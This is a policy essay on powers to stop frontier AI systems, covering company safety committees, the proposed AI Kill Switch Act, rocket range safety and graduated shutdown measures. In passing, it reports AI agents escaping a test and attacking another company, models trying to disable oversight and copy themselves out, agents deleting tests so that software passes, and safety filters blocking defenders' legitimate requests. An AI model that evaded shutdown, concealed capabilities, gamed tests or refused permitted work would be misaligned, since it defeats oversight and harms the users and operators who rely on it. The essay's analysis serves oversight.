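Security agencies know things about hackers and weapons that a developer doesn't, but the main things they lack are access to the models and staff to test them. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers would voluntarily give a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The terms of this scheme were still unpublished in September. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised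 by the advocacy group ARI, asked the president to release them. Outsiders can hardly judge how well an agency uses its powers without knowing what it has agreed with the companies.

On 2 June 2026, in the same week as the executive order, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework. Before release, the most capable models would have to be tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI's plan would therefore treat silence as permission, whereas the retailer's schedule treats it as refusal. The fewer staff CAISI had, the more deadlines it would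 be likely to miss, and the weaker the testing requirement would be.

In the formula, CAISI would help estimate p, and the developer would still apply its own threshold. OpenAI's plan includes liability for severe harms with no blanket exemption, which could lower that threshold. But Khan notes that this is still a single principle and that others would have to write the workable legal standard. The term "severe risk", on which the liability depends, is also undefined.

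CAISI would also develop its methods together with the companies it tests. The blueprint stresses resources that only the government has, such as classified intelligence and secure computers. Khan adds that the government lacks the developers' models, methods and talent, but she thinks it could acquire them and do the testing alone. She also questions the plan to build a new industry of private assessors for only about five frontier laboratories, since government testing could be faster and more independent.

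There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's version, since a testing body with no veto has less power to abuse, and an agency that would take most of the blame for a disaster might use a veto too readily. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stronger arrangement, based on aviation regulation, that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. Either plan needs a law, and the wording of that law would determine how much an official could do.

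### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI already has a holder with a written power to halt releases. In October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls that company and held about 26% of it, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments.

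Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power. The California memorandum also gives the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. When directors decide such matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

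That last rule is an attempt to set a to zero by law. People may not be able to follow it, because the Foundation's wealth depends heavily on the company that the committee may have to stop. The documents are much clearer about releases than about models already in service. A committee that can require "mitigation measures" could perhaps demand a shutdown, but neither document explicitly gives it that power.

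The commitments have some protection. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court hears disputes over the memorandum. But the Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up.

The committee has used its power at least a little. Not For Private Gain quotes trial testimony from the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than most holders of reserved powers can offer, though it would be stronger if outsiders knew which models were involved and why. A company that accepts a short delay may not comply when the committee asks it to abandon a product.

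The same group doubts that the committee is independent enough or has enough help. As of early September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The memorandum required a second such director by late October. OpenAI had instead added two directors to both boards, both of whom run notable OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time. OpenAI had also not published the contract containing the approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

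Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the company told the committee about its misbehaving agents before July. If it didn't, the committee's power to halt a release was no use during those weeks, and its part-time directors were unlikely to find out on their own.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's outside holder is one step further from the controls. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no claim on profits and generally no vote on anything else.

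The trustees therefore choose most of the directors but don't make the decisions themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. To stop a model that management wanted to keep running, they would first have to persuade the directors or replace them. The board would then have to give the order, and replace the chief executive if he refused. That process might work for a months-long dispute about the company's direction, but it would be too slow for a fault like Knight Capital's, which did its damage in 45 minutes.

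The trust has some ways to learn about problems early. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions by the board. Anthropic has since set up a safety and risk committee of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They are better placed to hear about a dangerous model quickly, but as company directors they are not outsiders.

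Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. That seems fair, given what the trustees can do. They are a useful protection against a board that neglects the company's purpose, but someone else has to be able to stop a model immediately.

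### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would have almost the reverse problem. They could notice trouble within hours from inside the company, but Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators today can "look and warn, but not stop", and the pledges, as they report them, don't change that. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is willing to admit evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

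A contract could give an evaluator a limited power to stop work, such as pausing an internal test for 24 hours, after which the company would need a regulator's consent to resume. The evaluator would need protection from retaliation, much as Toyota protects assembly workers who pull a cord to halt the production line. It would also need an income that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside checkers whom the company neither pays nor commands, even when they work in its building.

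Auditors have a more limited basis for judging a developer. Under OpenAI's blueprint, an independent auditor would check each large developer once a year, but Khan points out that the audit would test only whether the company had followed its own safety framework. Even a perfect audit would not help much if that framework was weak.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A voluntary agreement gives the auditor no legal power to stop a model. The board committee may well be able to stop one, but only because a company's board can already give orders to its managers.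 The accord could still be useful if auditors' findings reach somebody with authority to act on them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing all these arrangements by asking who can stop the system, how long they have been able to, and whether anyone has used or rehearsed the stop in front of an independent observer. OpenAI's committee can partly answer these questions, but the embedded evaluators can't yet.

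### The Pentagon and the limits a supplier keeps

All these arrangements limit the developer, but in its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to limit its customer. Anthropic's terms ruled out two military uses of its Claude models: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that might help a foreign adversary.

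The Pentagon argued that elected officials and military commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a private supplier is accountable to no one for those decisions. It also feared that a supplier with access to the model might disable or alter it during an operation. That would be an alarming power for any company, even one whose rules seemed sensible. If the system stops in the middle of a battle, the commander bears a C that no software firm would.

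Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and that surveillance law has not kept up with what AI can do. A supplier can normally refuse to sell something for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. If Anthropic is right that it cannot shut down a model the military has deployed, the two sides were fighting over authority, not over the technical ability to shut it down.

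In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute, but agreed to hear that case quickly. As of late April, Anthropic could keep working with other federal agencies but was still excluded from Pentagon contracts, and neither court had finally decided whether the designation was lawful.

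A limit that both sides accept before the sale is much easier to defend than one the supplier can change during an operation. A contract could list the forbidden uses, bar the supplier from altering or withdrawing a model already in use, and name a neutral body to settle disputes. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is also a reason not to make a defence ministry the sole holder of a power to stop AI systems. The Pentagon was a customer for Anthropic's models and could punish the company for its terms, so Anthropic would have had reason to doubt that any stop the Pentagon ordered was about safety.

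### Who may destroy a rocket

American rocketry has long separated the company that flies a rocket from the party that can destroy it in flight. At Cape Canaveral, a safety officer who worked for the military range traditionally watched the rocket's path and could detonate explosive charges on board by radio. Before the launch, engineers calculated how far the rocket could stray without endangering people on the ground. If it went past that limit, the officer's job was to destroy it, regardless of its cost.

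In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its two booster rockets flew on out of control. The range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. He didn't need consent from NASA or the boosters' manufacturer, both of which had a great deal to lose.

An independent officer can still be wrong. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron about four minutes after it left New Zealand, because they had lost the data showing where it was. Rocket Lab's investigation found that the rocket had been flying normally and that a contractor had set up the ground equipment incorrectly. The officials followed their rules, since an untracked rocket could be heading anywhere, but better information would have saved the rocket.

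A different rule applies before liftoff, and Rosenbacke and colleagues see it as a model for AI. The launch controller asks each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket on the ground, even if nobody else is persuaded. It makes sense to give many people this veto because a delay at that point does relatively little harm. Destroying a rocket in flight is irreversible, and very few people have the power to do it.

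Since then, the decision to destroy a rocket has moved to computers on board. In February 2017, SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 that relied on such a system. The computers track the rocket's position and speed, compare them with limits loaded before launch, and fire the charges if the rocket goes outside those limits. This requires no radio link or human reaction. Outside safety officials now exercise their influence earlier, by approving the limits and the equipment, and the device is carried on the operator's own vehicle.

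The approval therefore has to cover both when the charges should fire and whether they will work. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the onboard system fired its charges, but the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke apart.

The holder of a reserved power over an AI system could use the same approach for anything it can measure, such as spending, the number of agents running or a connection to a forbidden network. Stock exchanges already do this when they halt trading after prices fall by a fixed amount. Safety officials can mark the limits of a rocket's path on a map, but nobody can yet set such a limit for a model that may be hiding what it can do. A person still has to make that judgement, probably with less information than the company that built the model.

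## Writing a government shutdown power

The safety officers at Cape Canaveral knew their limits before a rocket launched. A government official who may stop an AI system also needs limits set in advance, so the law must do more than grant the power. It must specify which companies it covers, what controls they must keep ready, what has to happen before the official may act, what the official may then order, how a company can object, and what the penalty is for refusing.

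Governments have written very little law of this kind. Perez surveyed forty laws, technical standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found that only seven had a binding requirement about stopping. He counted any provision that lets a public authority order a halt, or that requires a company to carry one out or build in the means to do so. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Chinese regulations and two Korean statutes. The count includes enacted laws that have not yet taken effect.

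These provisions are slightly more common than seven out of forty suggests, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that do nearly the same thing. Counting those thirteen as one gives seven out of 28. But several of the seven do little to stop a dangerous system. California's Act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels on AI-generated content, and the system keeps running for everyone else. Perez finds that only the EU Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean statute provide for stopping a system in operation, and the EU leaves that to private companies.

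No American AI law lets an official stop a running system. The most detailed attempt to create such a power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, and Lieu's office has published a version dated 13 July. Under the bill, the company would carry out a shutdown order itself, and the Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

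The main laws and proposals differ in who may order a stop and what permits one:

| Law or proposal | Status | Who may order a stop | What permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted 2024, duties phased in | For a running high-risk system, only the company using it; the Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn | For the company, reason to think the system presents a risk |
| Korea's informatization act | In force; the shutdown article dates from 2020 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
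| Vietnam's AI law | In force since March 2026 | State agencies | A serious incident |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | No official; the developer had to be able to stop | Conditions the developer wrote in advance |
| California panel's recommendations | Published 18 November 2026; need legislation | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 | The Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident |

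### Who the law covers

The AI Kill Switch Act applies only if the computing used to develop a system is worth more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. To be covered, the company must also operate the system and offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The Act exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

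A cloud company could also meet these tests, because they cover anyone who operates a system that incorporates the technology and sells access to it. Amazon's Bedrock service would seem to qualify if it earned enough. Covering Amazon would be useful because developers have no access to the accounts where Amazon runs their models. The tests would not cover a company that only rents out processors.

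The wording of the revenue test supports two readings, one of which may leave a gap. Suppose a developer puts a new model on sale in March 2027. If the test applies to each model separately, the Secretary could not order a stop until January 2028, because the model earned nothing in 2026. Yet the first months are when users are most likely to discover faults that testing missed. If the test instead counts everything the company earns from such models, the law would cover an established developer from the first day.

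The computing test would become weaker as prices fell. Training worth $150 million today would be worth $75 million once prices halved, and the model could drop out of the law without becoming any safer. The Secretary could correct this in the updates to both definitions that the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after. But the Secretary would then both give the orders and help decide who has to obey them. A drafter could avoid much of the problem by setting the threshold as an amount of computing and applying the revenue test to the company as a whole.

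Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization applies, with no size test, to anyone who develops or uses "intelligent information technology" or provides services based on it. Any central agency head can tell any of them to activate an emergency shutdown. No dangerous system would fall outside the law on a technicality, but several agencies could tell a company to shut down its system, or none might because each expected another to act. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely, with no dedicated institution behind it, could cope with a real emergency. The American bill handles this much better by giving the power to one Secretary.

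### What controls a company must keep

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill tells the Secretary only to consider requiring finer controls, such as slowing the system, cutting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

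The sponsors describe this part more generously. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would "authorize and establish a graduated response framework". An order would have to be proportionate, but the company could not carry out a limited order if it had never built the controls to do so. A Secretary who wanted to disable only a model's hacking ability might find that the company could only turn everything off.

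The bill also doesn't require companies to demonstrate the controls before an emergency. California's panel would add such a requirement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as "verified risk-containment protocols". Under the federal bill, Homeland Security would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. That deadline falls three months after the one for the rule requiring companies to be able to do so.

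SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined shutdown more broadly. Developers would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" covering the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative under their control. Some operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability. Developers would have had to write down in advance when they would use the shutdown, but no official could have ordered one, so the bill would have created capacity while leaving authority with the company.

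The EU's AI Act also starts with the capacity to shut a system down. Its stop-button rule for high-risk systems, Article 14(4)(e), requires that the system halt "in a safe state", which the Act doesn't define. The missing definition matters little for software that scores job applications, but an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database may do more damage if it stops at once than if it finishes.

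### What permits an order

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary may act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
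- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights.

The minimum figures for deaths and damage hardly limit the power, because loss of control requires no damage. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make some software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. It has pursued a goal that nobody intended, so the Secretary could arguably find that an incident had occurred. Most of the examples in the definition are more serious, but they only illustrate it. The rule that an order must be proportionate is what protects the agent's developer. A narrower draft would also require the unintended goal to create a serious danger to somebody.

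Perez criticises the bill for reacting to a completed incident rather than to imminent harm. That is a fair reading of the wording, but incidents such as sabotage, concealment and loss of control can happen before anyone gets hurt. The larger difficulty is that the government has to find out about them. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is a long delay in an emergency. The Secretary could act on other information and subpoena documents, but would first need some reason to investigate.

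California's existing law, SB 53, allows 15 days for most reports of critical safety incidents, and the panel wants to shorten that to 48 hours. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act already require a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Perez points out that neither law gives whoever receives the report authority to stop the model.

Korea's trigger is imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam's comparable trigger applies to systems that were already running when its law took effect. A state authority may have them suspended if it decides that they risk causing serious harm. Perez finds that these are the only two triggers in his survey that are based on risk and don't depend on the regulated company's judgement. Article 26(5) of the EU Act requires deployers to suspend a dangerous system, but it relies on the deployer to judge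 whether the system is dangerous. The duty covers dangers that remain even when the deployer follows the provider's instructions, and the Act gives the deployer no independent way to discover them.

California's panel would let the state step in when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Jefferson Public Radio. This gives the company's engineers the first chance to act and spares the official from guessing which control to use. But a company can refuse by stalling, so the law would need to treat failure to contain the system by a fixed deadline as a refusal. The deadline would have to be short, because a fault like Knight Capital's could do all its damage while the state and the company were still talking.

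A trigger can be much more precise when the danger is narrow. California's PAUSE Act, which the legislature did not enact, dealt with companion chatbots talking to people in crisis. After a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to silence the chatbot until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The bill specified both what would stop the chatbot and what had to happen before it resumed, although the moderator would have worked for the operator. A frontier model can go wrong in too many ways for a single rule like this, but parts of a general law could still name specific triggers, such as an unauthorised copy of the model weights, which a company's logs might show.

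### Two cases from the summer of 2026

The bill's published text does little to support the claims by Lieu's office that it addresses the problems behind the OpenAI break-in of July 2026 and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June.

The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and it counts under the bill only if it takes place in a controlled environment. The July break-in began in such a test, but a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once OpenAI's agents left the controlled environment, because Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test.

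OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably reply that even a badly contained test is excluded, because the exclusion also covers "other structured testing". The bill doesn't define that phrase, which seems to mean tests that fall short of its conditions for red-teaming. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. The company did sell other models, so whether the bill applies may depend on whether it treats each model separately, as with the revenue test.

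A drafter could fix most of this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts on a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. The law would also have to cover models that companies use only internally. Even then, a shutdown order might have come too late in July, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

The June case is a worse fit. The government acted because someone had demonstrated a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and the list of incidents does not include a bypass. Nobody had shown that it caused deaths or damage. The list does include a system changing its own safety restrictions, but that is different from a person tricking a model into answering a forbidden question. A Homeland Security Secretary with the same evidence would probably have had to rely on another law, as the Commerce Department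 did.

Simply adding bypasses to the list would make the power too broad. Anthropic argued that this bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capabilities. An official who could ignore such points might be able to stop almost any model. A better trigger would require evidence that the bypass gives people substantial help in causing a specified kind of catastrophe, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The power could also be restricted to short, limited orders.

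### What an official may order, and for how long

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act could include any of the four required actions, from suspending one account to shutting down the system. The company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry, tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. This improves on the EU's Act, which requires companies and authorities to notify one another but doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

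The company must do these things "as soon as practicable", which could mean minutes or days. The Secretary could presumably put a deadline in the order, but the company could then argue that the deadline wasn't practicable. It would be safer to agree in advance on a time for each measure, as the retailer and its operator did.

The order must also be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That test omits the damage that the order itself may do. The Secretary has to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat that duty. An order that was proportionate to the incident might still take the model away from an ambulance service that relied on it.

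More seriously, the bill sets no expiry date for a shutdown order and doesn't specify what a company must show to have it lifted. Officials who expect to be blamed for any later disaster would have little reason to lift it. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, lapse after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary, and set out the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them.

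He would also let the agency give orders to cloud companies, model hosts and the services that carry an agent's requests to its tools. Under the bill, orders can go only to the covered company, so if that company's own shutdown failed, the Secretary could not use this power to make the data centre cut the system off. Perez found no law in force that covers servers, processors or the electricity supply.

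The European Commission has a slower power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The request is binding in practice, because the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. National authorities can demand similar corrections for dangerous AI systems, and may allow up to 15 working days to make them. These powers are suited to removing a product from the market, but they are too slow to be of much use against an agent that is already deleting files.

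### Objecting to an order

Suppose the Secretary issues an order at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to petition for reconsideration, and the order remains in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer. A company that petitions at the last moment may therefore wait until the following Monday.

It makes sense that the petition doesn't suspend the order, because otherwise a company could keep a dangerous system running for another week just by filing one. But the official who gave the order also decides the petition, and can reject it by doing nothing. The first independent review is by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the company has 60 days from the order to request it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and doesn't specify whether the judges may suspend the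 order while they consider the case.

A drafter could keep the order's immediate effect but add a time limit. For example, the order might lapse after seven days unless the government showed a judge why it should be extended. The company would still have to stop at once, but the Secretary could no longer keep it stopped for months by staying silent.

Only the company can use the bill's appeal procedure. A hospital or bank that depends on the model would learn about the order from the company and could not use the procedure to ask for an exception. The company might not argue very hard for their exception, especially if its lawyers are mainly trying to show that no incident occurred.

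### What disobedience costs

A company that violated the Act could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it broke the emergency provisions. Even the larger fine is small relative to the revenue of the companies most likely to receive an order. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That is about $178 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 11% of its daily revenue.

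If an order stopped all of Anthropic's models, the company would lose $178 million of revenue a day by obeying and risk a fine of $20 million a day by refusing. Over the seven days that a petition could take, the totals would be about $1.2 billion and $140 million. These figures somewhat overstate the incentive to refuse, because a stopped company saves on computing and an order might affect only one model. But if the fine were the only consequence, refusing would still be cheaper whenever obeying cost the company more than $20 million a day after those savings.

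Besides the fine, a company would face other pressures to comply. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that then defied a court's injunction would be in contempt. The company would also have to explain to customers why it was running a system that the government had called dangerous. These pressures are probably stronger than the fine. A lawsuit takes time, however, and so does a fine, which the Secretary can impose only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

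The same fine would be severe for the smallest company covered. A firm with $500 million of annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so $20 million would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. A fine tied to the revenue of the system ordered to stop would suit both companies better. A fine of 150% of that revenue, for instance, would always exceed what the company took in by continuing to run the system.

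In the EU, a developer that ignores a request under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $65 billion of turnover, the maximum would be $1.95 billion, which the American bill's top fine would reach after 97 days. The highest fine in China's 2026 regulation of human-like chatbots is only 200,000 yuan, or less than $30,000, so enforcement must rely mainly on the power to order the service stopped.

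The American bill also excuses a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this applies to emergency orders as well as to routine duties. A company whose shutdown control failed on the day of an order could have a month to repair it and avoid up to $600 million in fines. The provision is reasonable for a missing log file, but it should not apply once the Secretary has given an order.

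### Whether the bill would work

A common objection is that the switch may not exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but very strong AI systems run across many computers, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A Secretary's order doesn't solve that problem. If a model had copied itself to someone else's machines, the copy would keep running even if the developer fully obeyed the order.

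Supporters can answer that this is a reason to make companies build the controls. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues in the sponsors' press release that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. That seems right, and the duty to maintain controls would be worth having even if no Secretary ever gave an order. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute adds that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. These results support acting early, but they also show why an order addressed only to the developer might not be enough.

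Perez's incident data partly support both sides. Legal authority was what was missing in 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent, whereas 30 of the 35 agentic cases among them lacked the technical means. On those figures, the bill's duty to keep working controls would matter more for agents than its power to give orders. But only six of the 30 were software agents. Most of the others were vehicles and robots, which are weaker evidence about a hosted frontier model.

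Some of the bill's supporters also expect it to help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes and predicts that developers who have them will release products faster and win customers from those who don't. If so, companies have a commercial reason to build the controls without a law. His argument is therefore better evidence that companies can afford the duty than that an official should hold the shutdown power. The case for that power is stronger when a company would rather not stop, as in the earlier example where it bears only a tenth of the harm.

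The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The question was about the capability, which is the easier part of the bill to defend, so the result doesn't show that voters would accept a shutdown order with no expiry date, or one based on a definition as broad as the bill's.

### Where the proposals stand

On 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins on 3 January. If that fails, he would have to reintroduce it, but conditions would be more favorable. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave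 Democrats majorities in both chambers.

Lieu's bill competes with a Senate proposal from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources considered the Senate proposal the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its text was not yet public, but Cruz described it as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, which would leave out much of what Lieu's bill covers.

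California has moved faster but has no shutdown power yet either. In September Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, issued an executive order asking for recommendations on a kill switch by 16 November. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order didn't require companies to install one. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other companies. Newsom published the panel's recommendations on 18 November, and legislators could propose bills based on them starting 7 December.

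Congress may also limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would threaten the panel's 48-hour reporting rule, but an emergency shutdown power does not clearly fall into any of those three areas. One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that are more protective. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

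If Congress and California both created a shutdown power, a federal official and a state official could each stop the same model. A developer that couldn't separate out its Californian users would have to withdraw the model everywhere, much as Anthropic did in June when it couldn't separate out foreigners. The laws would need to specify whether a company that had satisfied the Secretary could restart the model while California's order was still in force.

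## Making sure a running system can be stopped

An operator can obey an order from any government to stop a system only if it has already built the controls to do so. A law can require a company to keep such controls, but engineers still have to decide what each one stops. A single off switch is a poor choice because it does far more harm than necessary when one customer is misusing a system, and it may stop too little when an agent has already sent instructions to other companies.

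### A ladder of measures

Graduated measures are responses that range from blocking one account to shutting down the whole system. Stronger measures stop more of the system and usually harm more people who did nothing wrong.

| Measure | What it halts | What keeps running | Who is harmed by the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | One customer's or agent's access | Everyone else's use, and any other account the same person has | An innocent customer, if the operator picks the wrong account |
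| Throttle | Work above a set rate | The same behaviour, more slowly | Everyone who has to wait |
| Remove a tool or capability | One kind of action, such as refunds | All other actions | People with a good reason to need that action |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that the newer version introduced | The service, with the older version's faults | Customers who rely on the newer features |
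| Suspend | All new work | Instructions already sent elsewhere | Everyone who depends on the service, usually briefly |
| Shut down | The whole service | Instructions already sent, and any copies on other machines | The same people, for longer |

An operator can block one agent only if it can tell that agent apart from the others. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in, many of the company's test agents shared one credential for the internal store of software components, so nobody could have revoked it for a single agent. Each of the retailer's 200 agents should have its own credential.

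Throttling, or limiting how fast a system works, gives people more time to intervene when harm builds up through many small actions, but it does almost nothing to stop an agent that can delete a database in one action.

Removing a tool is fairly simple, because an ordinary program carries out the model's requests and the operator can set that program to block them. Removing an ability from the model itself, such as its skill at hacking, is harder to do quickly. Developers often add a filter that blocks requests on the subject, but it also blocks people with good reasons to ask. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff sent records of the July attack to commercial models for analysis. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

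Returning to an earlier version keeps the service going, but it helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault. Perez notes that Microsoft's internal standard for AI calls for developers to describe how they would do this and how long the change would take to reach every place where the system runs. The fault lasts until the slowest place has changed, so if 190 agents return to the old version within a minute and ten take an hour, it lasts an hour. One machine can be enough to cause a disaster, as Knight Capital's began with one server out of eight.

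Suspension freezes the agents and saves their unfinished work, so the operator can restart them in minutes. A shutdown also turns off the machines, which makes an accidental restart less likely and a deliberate one slower.

An operator doesn't have to try every lesser measure before shutting a system down. Giving each of the five lesser measures ten minutes to work would delay a shutdown by 50 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. When harm is growing quickly and nobody knows the cause, it is safer to suspend everything and then restore the parts that are clearly working.

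### Six places to stop an agent

Suppose the retailer's agents start refunding orders that nobody complained about. People could try to stop them in at least six places:

- The developer can stop its model from answering the agents. They can then make no new decisions, but refunds they have already requested may still go through. If the retailer has set up a second model as a backup, the agents may switch to it.
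- The retailer can revoke the agents' credentials, which works whatever the model writes. But it covers only the credentials that somebody remembered to list, and some services let a program that has already logged in carry on for a while.
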